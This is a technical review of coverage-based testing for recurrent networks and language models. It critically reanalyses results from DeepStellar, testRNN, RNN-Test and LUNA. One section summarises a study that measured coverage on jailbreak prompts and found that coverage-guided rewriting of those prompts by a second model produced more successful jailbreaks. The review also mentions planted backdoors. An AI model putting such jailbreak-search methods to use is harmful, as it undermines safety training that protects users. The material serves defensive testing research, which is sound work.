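An earlier version of testRNN's results favoured guidance more. Guo and colleagues quote that version as reporting 26 failures in 2,000 tests with random changes and 63 with targeted mutation. But the targeted mutation altered the images nearly four times as much.

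Du and colleagues report a far larger advantage for DeepStellar. The table gives the average number of distinct failing images over the five six-hour runs on each digit network:

| Method | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by states | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| Guided by transitions | 41,614 | 35,228 |
| Random | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| DeepTest, with neuron coverage on the unrolled network | 300 | 244 |

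State-guided testing found 39 times as many failing images as random testing on the LSTM, but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU. The paper's headline claim of three times as many fits only the GRU. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, and the guided methods found roughly similar numbers of failures on both, but random testing found nine times as many on the GRU as on the LSTM. Du and colleagues don't explain this difference or report how much the five runs varied. The GRU ratio is the safer estimate of state guidance's advantage over random testing.

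The same runs confirm that neuron coverage on an unrolled network is a poor guide for testing. DeepTest found about a seventh as many failures as unguided random testing on the LSTM and about an eightieth as many on the GRU.

Coverage does not explain why some methods found more failures than others. On the LSTM, random testing covered many more transitions than state guidance, but state guidance found far more failures. Transition guidance covered the most transitions and as many states as state guidance, yet found fewer than half as many failures.

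Repeated changes to the same images may be a better explanation. DeepStellar puts some correctly classified images back in the queue and alters them again, so they can move further from the seeds each time. State guidance keeps a smaller queue than transition guidance and returns to each image more often. Du and colleagues describe their baseline only as random testing without coverage guidance. If it made a single change to a seed each time, the experiment measured the benefit of combining changes as well as that of coverage.

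A better baseline would put correctly classified images back in the queue at random, as often as the guided search does, without using coverage. Any remaining difference would come from the choice of images. Counting failing seeds would also help, because the 87,596 failing images came from at most 100 seeds, an average of at least 876 images per failing seed, and many may be near-copies.

### Does coverage improve a gradient search?

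RNN-Test's objective combines a search for unusual states with a coverage term. To measure what the coverage term contributes, a tester needs results for the same search with and without it. Guo and colleagues don't give failure counts for RNN-Test's adversary search alone, but they do provide this comparison for another attack. It is an adaptation of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the input in the direction that increases the network's prediction error:

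| Network | Measure | No coverage term | Neuron | Hidden state | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Perplexity | 240.07 | 241.23 | 256.91 | 256.91 |
| Language model | Inputs generated | 95.78% | 98.69% | 97.65% | 100% |
| Spelling corrector | Word error rate | 7.19 | 6.99 | 7.46 | 7.14 |
| Spelling corrector | Success rate | 73.61% | 73.61% | 73.61% | 70.83% |
| DeepSpeech | Word error rate | 6.65 | 6.70 | 6.75 | 6.80 |
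| DeepSpeech | Success rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The success rate is the share of generated inputs that made performance worse. Adding state coverage left the success rate at 90% on DeepSpeech and did not improve it on the spelling corrector. The clearest gain was a 7% rise in perplexity on the language model, although higher perplexity can also mean the altered text is more unusual. Hidden-state and cell-state guidance produced identical perplexity, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

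RNN-Test succeeded on 100% of the speech recordings and FGSM on 90%, but Guo and colleagues used only 20 recordings, so this is a difference of about two. If two equally good methods differed on exactly two recordings, both differences would favour the same method half the time. They ran each method three times, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but doesn't add recordings.

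The severity of the errors is somewhat better evidence for RNN-Test. Its average word error rate on speech was 8.10 with hidden-state guidance and 7.80 with cell-state guidance, compared with 6.65 for FGSM. The coverage term may not explain the difference, since adding it to FGSM hardly changed the error rate. RNN-Test's search for unusual combinations of states could account for most of it. Guo and colleagues report the average size of the noise only for RNN-Test, so it's also unclear whether FGSM changed the recordings as much.

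The success rates on the spelling corrector also come from a small sample. RNN-Test with cell-state guidance had a success rate of 76.39%, compared with 73.61% for FGSM. Guo and colleagues used 160 test sentences, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 160. The percentages do equal 55/72 and 53/72, so if the true count is 72, the difference is two sentences.

Guo and colleagues also tried coverage guidance alone, without any adversary search. These are the results alongside those for random changes:

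| Network | Measure | Random changes | Neuron | Hidden state | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Perplexity | 229.97 | None found | 238.07 | 236.96 |
| Spelling corrector | Word error rate | 7.10 | 7.03 | 7.48 | 8.00 |
| Spelling corrector | Success rate | 64.58% | 73.61% | 75.00% | 77.78% |
| DeepSpeech | Word error rate | 5.35 | 5.45 | 5.65 | 5.35 |
| DeepSpeech | Success rate | 40.67% | 10% | 40% | 55% |

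The best evidence that state coverage can guide the search comes from the spelling corrector. Cell-state guidance alone produced a higher word error rate than any other method in the study, including RNN-Test's full objective, which reached 7.49. A search that ignores prediction error can therefore find changes that raise the error rate.

The speech results are much less encouraging, because coverage guidance alone did little more than random noise. Cell-state guidance counted as successful on 55% of the recordings, but the average word error rate fell from 5.50 on the original recordings to 5.35, so the decreases in error rate must have been larger in total than the increases. Random noise produced the same average error rate, and its success rate was almost the same as that of hidden-state guidance.

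State coverage also modestly improved DLFuzz, a gradient method that normally uses neuron coverage. Replacing neuron coverage with hidden-state coverage raised its speech success rate from 67.5% to 75%, although the average word error rate fell slightly, from 6.18 to 6.15. On the language model, the share of inputs for which DLFuzz generated a changed version rose from 95.42% to 97.44%. But Guo and colleagues list the rate for DLFuzz with neuron coverage as 93.59% in another table, a discrepancy about as large as the improvement.

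RNN-Test's adversary rate of 69.6% on digits is not comparable with testRNN's 3.15%, because the first is a share of seeds and the second is a share of tests. RNN-Test also attacked a different network, with one LSTM layer and 96.88% accuracy, while the testRNN paper describes a digit network with two LSTM layers and 98.7% accuracy.

testRNN's later results allow a rough comparison by seed. Targeted mutation caused failures from 32 of 200 seeds, or 16%, with an average of 50 tests per seed. RNN-Test's 69.6% is still much higher, which suggests that following the gradient works better than adding random noise to digits. It isn't evidence that coverage helps, since both tools used coverage guidance.

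### Do suites with higher coverage expose more failures?

Larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and more failures, even if coverage has no effect of its own. Suppose each coverage condition is met by one input in 500, and 2% of inputs fail regardless of which conditions they meet. The expected coverage of a suite of $n$ inputs is:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

Suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs would have about 18%, 63% and 86% coverage, and 2, 10 and 20 failures on average. Coverage and failures would be almost perfectly correlated across these suites, but coverage would not predict failures among suites of the same size.

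Guo and colleagues found weak positive or even negative correlations between coverage and model performance on their language model, spelling corrector and speech recogniser, but they don't publish these correlations. On DeepSpeech, for example, higher coverage did not go with a higher success rate or word error rate. They conclude that testers assessing a testing method should give more weight to the model's performance than to coverage.

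This finding deserves some weight because Guo and colleagues were evaluating their own criteria and had no reason to want a negative result. But it doesn't rule out a useful relationship between coverage and finding vulnerabilities. Their methods differed by less than 5% in coverage for the same number of inputs, and neuron coverage was almost identical throughout, so any effect of coverage would have been hard to detect. A stronger experiment would compare test suites of the same size with coverage ranging from, say, 30% to 90%.

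The comparison of testRNN with DeepStellar comes closer to this. Each search generated 100,000 digit tests from the same number of seeds, and the suites varied widely in coverage. The coverage figures below come from the minimal versions of the suites:

| Search | Failures | Basic state | Boundary | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStellar, guided by states | 1,588 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DeepStellar, guided by transitions | 1,661 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
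| testRNN, random | 1,778 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| testRNN, targeted | 1,830 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across the four suites, failures increase with boundary and temporal coverage, as one would expect if those criteria predicted failures. But boundary coverage rises twentyfold while failures rise by only 15%. The two suites with the most failures have the lowest basic state coverage, so the results don't support using that criterion to predict failures. With only four suites from two tools that alter images differently, the differences in failures could easily be due to the tools rather than the coverage.

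Studies of feedforward networks have also questioned the link. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the original test set's coverage of different image classifiers and compared it with each classifier's robustness. They assessed robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to the input must be before it can alter the network's answer, so a higher score means greater robustness. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the output can change as the input changes.

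On both MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score was between −0.16 and −0.29, so higher coverage went with slightly lower robustness. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Among the other criteria, Dong and colleagues found only one positive correlation, a weak one between the CLEVER score on CIFAR10 and strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons that exceed an upper limit.

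A correlation of −0.29 is small, accounting for about 8% of the variation between networks. Dong and colleagues also kept the test set fixed and varied the network, whereas a tester usually has one network and wants to know which test suite will reveal more failures. Their result is a good reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of a robust network, but it doesn't rule out that raising coverage on a particular network would expose more errors.

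Dong and colleagues also found that most coverage criteria correlate with one another, apart from boundary coverage. High scores on several criteria may therefore provide much less evidence than high scores on the same number of independent criteria would.

To test the claim properly on a recurrent network, a researcher could generate one large pool of altered inputs and check which ones fail. They would then draw, for example, 1,000 suites of 200 inputs each, taking one input from each of the same 200 seeds so that the suites don't differ in size or seeds. Finally, they would compare coverage with the number of failures among suites whose inputs had changed by similar amounts. A clear positive correlation would support using coverage to choose between suites.

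### The case for diverse failures

Huang and colleagues accept that coverage may not correlate strongly with adversarial inputs, but argue that this is the wrong standard because a useful test suite should expose many different kinds of natural failure rather than as many failures as possible. They compare this with ordinary software, where running more of the code lowers the chance of missing a defect but does not guarantee finding any particular one.

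A gradient attack can produce hundreds of failures by pushing an input in nearly the same direction each time, so fixing their cause might repair only one weakness. A search that found fewer failures with more varied causes could improve the network more.

A retraining study by Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), cited by Huang and colleagues, gives some indirect support to the idea that coverage-guided tests and gradient attacks find different weaknesses. If they found the same ones, we would expect training a network on failures from one method to protect it against the other, but it did not necessarily do so.

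Guo and colleagues report that *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that neuron coverage adds little because it leads to changes similar to those of ordinary gradient attacks, but reply that this may not apply to their own criteria for recurrent states.

Huang and colleagues' own measurements of diversity come from just two digit seeds. A spread score closer to zero means that the changes point in more varied directions:

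| Search | Spread, seed 1 | Spread, seed 2 | Average change, seed 1 | Average change, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testRNN | −0.277 | −0.289 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| DeepStellar | −0.468 | −0.438 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Gradient attack | −0.598 | −0.556 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

testRNN's failures were both more spread out and closer to the seeds. But DeepStellar also uses coverage guidance, and its scores were much worse than testRNN's. This suggests that the way a tool alters images matters more than whether it uses coverage. Unguided random noise has an expected score close to testRNN's anyway, so coverage may deserve no credit for the diversity.

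The counts of failing seeds are better evidence for the argument. Targeted mutation found failures from 14 more digit seeds and 44 more video seeds than random changes did. But larger changes may have caused some of the increase, and failures from different seeds can share a cause.

For a digit network, a tester could measure diversity more directly by counting how many of the 90 possible confusions occur, such as reading a 4 as a 9. The tester could draw 200 genuine failures from a guided search and 200 from a random one, then compare the counts. For film reviews, people could sort the failures by cause, such as negation, sarcasm or rare words. If the guided search found more kinds of failure with the same number of network runs, it would be useful even if it found fewer failures in total.

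### Faults in deployed systems

None of the papers on DeepCruiser, DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test counts faults in a system that people were using. The closest to such a system that they tested is DeepSpeech, a publicly released speech recogniser. Du and colleagues describe DeepCruiser as effective at exposing real-world defects in such systems, but their evidence is the word error rate of recordings they altered. They report no faults that DeepSpeech's developers confirmed or fixed, or that users encountered.

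Researchers could get closer to an answer by planting known faults in a network. Mutation testing does this to judge the quality of a test suite, and Du and colleagues mention versions for neural networks. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that classifies digits, but they measured coverage with images that already contained the trigger. They did not check whether testRNN could find the trigger by itself.

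A researcher could train 20 copies of a film-review network, each with a different planted phrase that makes it give the wrong label. Coverage-guided and unguided searches would then get the same number of network runs on each copy. The researcher would count the planted faults that each search exposed, so hundreds of near-identical failures from one fault would count once.

Planted faults may differ from those that arise in ordinary training, so a developer with a deployed system should also use its records. For example, the developer of a speech recogniser could, with users' permission, collect the transcripts they corrected over three months and group the mistakes by cause. The developer could then check which causes the test suites built before release had revealed. If high-coverage suites had revealed more causes than other suites of the same size, the developer would have a good reason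 to aim for high coverage before the next release.

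## Applying state coverage to transformers and state-space models

DeepCruiser, DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test all test networks that compress their past inputs into vectors of fixed size. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, instead store separate vectors for every token (a word or part of a word) and combine them through a mechanism called attention whenever they process a new one, so the information they carry forward grows with the text. State-space models such as Mamba and recent recurrent designs such as RWKV and xLSTM do carry a fixed-size state, but it differs from an LSTM's in ways that affect some coverage criteria.

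### Choosing what to record in a transformer

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward network, and every block produces one vector per token. Llama-7b has 32 blocks that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, or 131,072 in total (Song, Xie et al., 2023, *LUNA*). The simplest substitute for a hidden state is the output of one block at each token. These vectors form a trace, and a tester can reduce their dimension with PCA and group them into abstract states, as in DeepStellar.

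A Markov chain built from a transformer's vectors at successive tokens is less justified than one built from an LSTM's states. An LSTM's current hidden and cell states, together with the next input, determine its next state. In a transformer, two texts can produce the same vector at one token and different vectors at the next, even if the next token is the same, because attention also uses the earlier tokens.

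*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) examined such chains using sequences from hidden Markov models with known transition probabilities. In the easy version of the task, an untrained transformer had nearly the same transition structure as the trained one. In a harder version, where the sequences revealed less about the hidden process, the trained transformer lost its advantage. A clear transition table may therefore reflect patterns in the input rather than what the network learned, so a tester should build the same table from an untrained copy as a control.

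Ren and colleagues avoid traces by averaging each neuron's value over all the tokens in a text. Every text then has the same number of units regardless of length, which removes one of the problems with unrolled recurrent networks. But, as with temporal coverage, averaging hides brief events. If a neuron has a value of 0.9 at one token and 0.1 at the other 19, its average is 0.14, so it counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.5.

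### Abstract states in LUNA

LUNA is the closest counterpart to DeepStellar for language models. Song and colleagues build its state model as follows:

1. Run the language model on data for a particular task and store the block outputs at each token.
2. Reduce them with PCA, to between 3 and 10 dimensions for a grid or between 512 and 2,048 for clustering.
3. Group the results into abstract states, using either a grid or 200 to 600 clusters. The grid version can also group windows of two or three consecutive states.
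4. Count the transitions to make a Markov chain, or fit a hidden Markov model, which adds a second layer of unobserved states behind the abstract ones.
5. Give each state or transition a score related to the failure of interest.

To detect false answers, LUNA gives each abstract state the average truthfulness of the recorded answers that passed through it. With $\bar\theta(\bar s_t)$ for the score of the state at token $t$, a new answer of $n$ tokens scores:

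$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bar\theta(\bar s_t)$$

A low score marks the answer as suspicious. Here too, averaging can hide a short error. If 95 tokens pass through states that score 0.8 and five pass through states that score 0.1, the average is still 0.765. To detect adversarial text and unusual writing styles, LUNA instead averages the transition probabilities.

Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the share of settings for which transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases, then the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

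| Task | Model | Settings with a significant difference | Mean area | Best area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual writing style | Alpaca | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual writing style | Llama 2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial text | Alpaca | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial text | Llama 2 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers to questions | Alpaca | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers to questions | Llama 2 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
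| Faulty code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Faulty code (MBPP) | CodeLlama | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Wrong code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wrong code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The traces clearly contain some information about failures, but the mean areas are too low for a reliable detector. Even these means are inflated, because Song and colleagues calculated them only from the settings that showed a significant difference. If the remaining settings did no better than guessing, the mean for adversarial text on Alpaca would fall from 0.59 to about 0.55. The best areas are the highest of up to 180 attempts, so they probably overstate what a tester would get on new data.

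The best setting also changes from model to model. For adversarial text, it was a ten-dimensional grid with more than 100 billion possible cells on Alpaca, but a five-dimensional grid with about 760,000 possible cells on Llama 2. Plain Markov chains took the top five places on every task, so the hidden Markov models weren't worth the extra fitting.

Song and colleagues use "coverage" differently from the recurrent-network tools. In LUNA, it measures how many states and transitions in the test data were missing from the training data, and a low number is good because it means the abstract model is nearly complete. A tester searching for neglected behaviour, by contrast, wants to find unseen states. LUNA doesn't generate inputs, so its results don't show whether state coverage would help a search on a transformer.

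### Ordinary and hostile prompts

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested whether five older criteria, all designed for feedforward networks, respond to jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model produce content it should refuse. One was neuron coverage. Of the other four, top-k neuron coverage counts neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one input, and top-k neuron patterns count the different combinations of most active neurons. TensorFuzz coverage counts clusters of layer outputs that are more than a set distance apart. Neural coverage, which is different from neuron coverage, adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary, alone and together.

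They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and either added 500 more or replaced 500 of them. Paraphrases of ordinary prompts served as a control, since a good criterion should treat them as nearly redundant. These are the average changes in coverage over four models, measured in the attention layers at the last token of the prompt:

| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Hostile prompts added | Paraphrases substituted | Hostile prompts substituted |
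|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | +3.2% | +15.2% | −4.0% | +10.7% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | +7.5% | +17.4% | −5.6% | +5.6% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | +33.0% | +33.0% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | +24.1% | +45.9% | −5.6% | +15.9% |
| Neural coverage | +2.8% | +44.0% | +0.7% | +41.0% |

Zhou and colleagues consider neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage the most effective, because both separated the two kinds of prompt consistently across models. Neural coverage had the largest average gap, but its increase for hostile prompts ranged from 5% on Llama 2 to 109% on OPT-125M, the smallest model. Most of the gap for TensorFuzz coverage came from OPT-125M, and it barely separated the prompts on Llama 2 or Gemma 2.

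Zhou and colleagues also conclude that all five criteria detect hostile prompts, but the table doesn't support this for top-k patterns. Adding 500 prompts to 1,500 is a 33% increase, so nearly every prompt must have had its own pattern in the attention layers, where the criterion effectively measured the number of prompts.

A rise in coverage doesn't show that a prompt got past a model's safety training. Neuron coverage rose most, by 24%, on Pythia-12B, which has had no such training. The hostile prompts also differ from ordinary ones in form as well as intent, and either could explain the increase. Measuring coverage on harmless requests written in the same form would separate the two explanations.

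The difference between hostile prompts and paraphrases was largest at the last token of the prompt and generally shrank as the larger models generated their answers, so a tester looking for unusual prompts can record the vector at that token. Finding errors within answers requires a vector for every generated token. For example, when a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air, LUNA's trace entered an abnormal state at the word "denser", which a measurement taken before the answer would have missed.

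Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish hostile prompts from ordinary ones by the number of active neurons in each block. Its average accuracy was about 94%. It was less accurate on a set of ordinary questions from outside its training data, and on Pythia-12B it wrongly flagged 18% of them as hostile.

### Unfamiliar text or errors?

Zhou and colleagues found large differences between very different kinds of text. Ren and colleagues reported an increase of only 0.32% for erroneous inputs over merely noisy ones, but they had altered both groups of texts in similar ways, so the groups differed mainly in whether the model then made a mistake. Together, the results suggest that these criteria respond much more to unfamiliar text than to errors.

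Another experiment by Ren and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared 5,000 varied texts with suites made by repeatedly altering a small sample of those texts. On classification tasks, coverage correctly ranked the suites by variety in 26 of 33 cases. On Llama 2, neuron boundary coverage was 45% for the varied texts and 26% for an equally large suite of altered copies. Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to check that a test suite isn't full of near-duplicates.

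The evidence on guided searches is less clear. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 seeds with each method:

| Guidance | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 18.15% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 18.01% |
| All three | 20.45% |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be due to chance. The gain from all three criteria combined is too large for that, but some of it may come from accumulated changes, as with DeepStellar. The guided search puts altered texts back in the queue and alters them again, while the baseline appears to alter only the original seeds. Combining the criteria also returns more texts to the queue, because a text needs to increase only one of them.

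Zhou and colleagues used coverage to choose which hostile prompts a second language model should rewrite. By the fifth round, the guided search had 32 successes and random selection had 12. But the counts were already 6 and 2 in the first round. According to the published procedure, both searches were still rewriting the original five prompts then, so guidance could not have caused that threefold difference. Because chance alone produced so large a gap, the experiment needs many more starting prompts and repeated runs.

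To make coverage more relevant to failures, *RACC* (2026) measures it along directions in the hidden states that correspond to safety-related concepts, rather than the directions that vary most. It finds these directions using inputs related to the concepts. This also reduces the number of values to track. However, a tester needs examples of each concept in advance, so a kind of failure that nobody has thought of may have no direction of its own.

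All of these methods require access to internal values, which a commercial service may not provide. *AgentAssay* (2026) measures coverage outside the network, for AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Its states combine the agent's position in the workflow, stored variables and a fingerprint of the recent conversation. The number of possible states is unlimited, so there is no natural denominator. If the tests reach $n$ distinct abstract states, coverage is:

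$$C_{\text{state}}=1-e^{-n/\lambda}$$

$\lambda$ is the number of states the tester expects for that type of agent. If $\lambda$ is 50, reaching 50 states gives 63% coverage and reaching 100 gives 86%. If $\lambda$ is 100, reaching 50 states gives 39%, so readers can't interpret the percentage unless the tester also reports $\lambda$.

### Which criteria carry over

Abstract-state criteria do not depend on the LSTM's gates, and Golshanrad and Faghih applied theirs to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. One of their criteria pairs each final abstract state with the network's label, and it would also work on a transformer that classifies text.

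Mamba updates its state at each step with a simpler rule than an LSTM:

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

The factors in $\bar A_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current input, so they act much like a forget gate. RWKV also uses decay factors. xLSTM keeps the LSTM's gates and cell state, but some of its gates can exceed 1 and some of its blocks store the cell state as a matrix. A tester can flatten a 64 × 64 matrix into a vector of 4,096 numbers and apply PCA as usual.

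| Criterion | What it needs | Transformer | Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract states and transitions | One vector per step | Yes, once the tester has chosen a vector | Yes |
| Step-wise and temporal | One vector per step and its usual range | Yes, once the tester has chosen a vector | Yes |
| Hidden state | One vector per step | Yes, once the tester has chosen a vector | Yes |
| Boundary | A forget gate | No direct equivalent | Yes, using the forget gate or decay factors |
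| Cell state | Memory values that pass through tanh | No | Only with new section limits |

Cell state coverage needs new limits because these models don't pass their memory through tanh. If a Mamba state decays by a factor of 0.9 at each step and gains 1 from the input, it approaches 10. RNN-Test's top section would put every value above about 1.1 in the same group, including 2 and 10. Limits taken from recorded states, such as the cutoffs for the lowest and highest 5%, would fit each model's scale.

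In transformers, too, the right threshold for neuron coverage depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues had to set it at 0.1 on their smallest model and 50 on their largest. The usual remedy is to take activation ranges from the training data, but this is impractical for a large language model, since storing the hidden states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. A tester has to use a smaller reference sample instead, so "unseen" only means that the sample didn't reach that state.

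No one appears to have published a state-coverage test of a state-space model. However, interpretability researchers have recorded the states such a test would need, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes how to check them against a slower step-by-step calculation. The recorded and calculated values agreed to about 0.0000016 for Mamba-1 and to between 0.002 and 0.004 for Mamba-3, which ran at lower numerical precision. The larger errors limit how finely a test can divide state values into intervals. A value that is off by 0.004 has about a 0.4% chance of landing in the wrong interval when intervals are 1 wide, and about a 40% chance when they are 0.01 wide.
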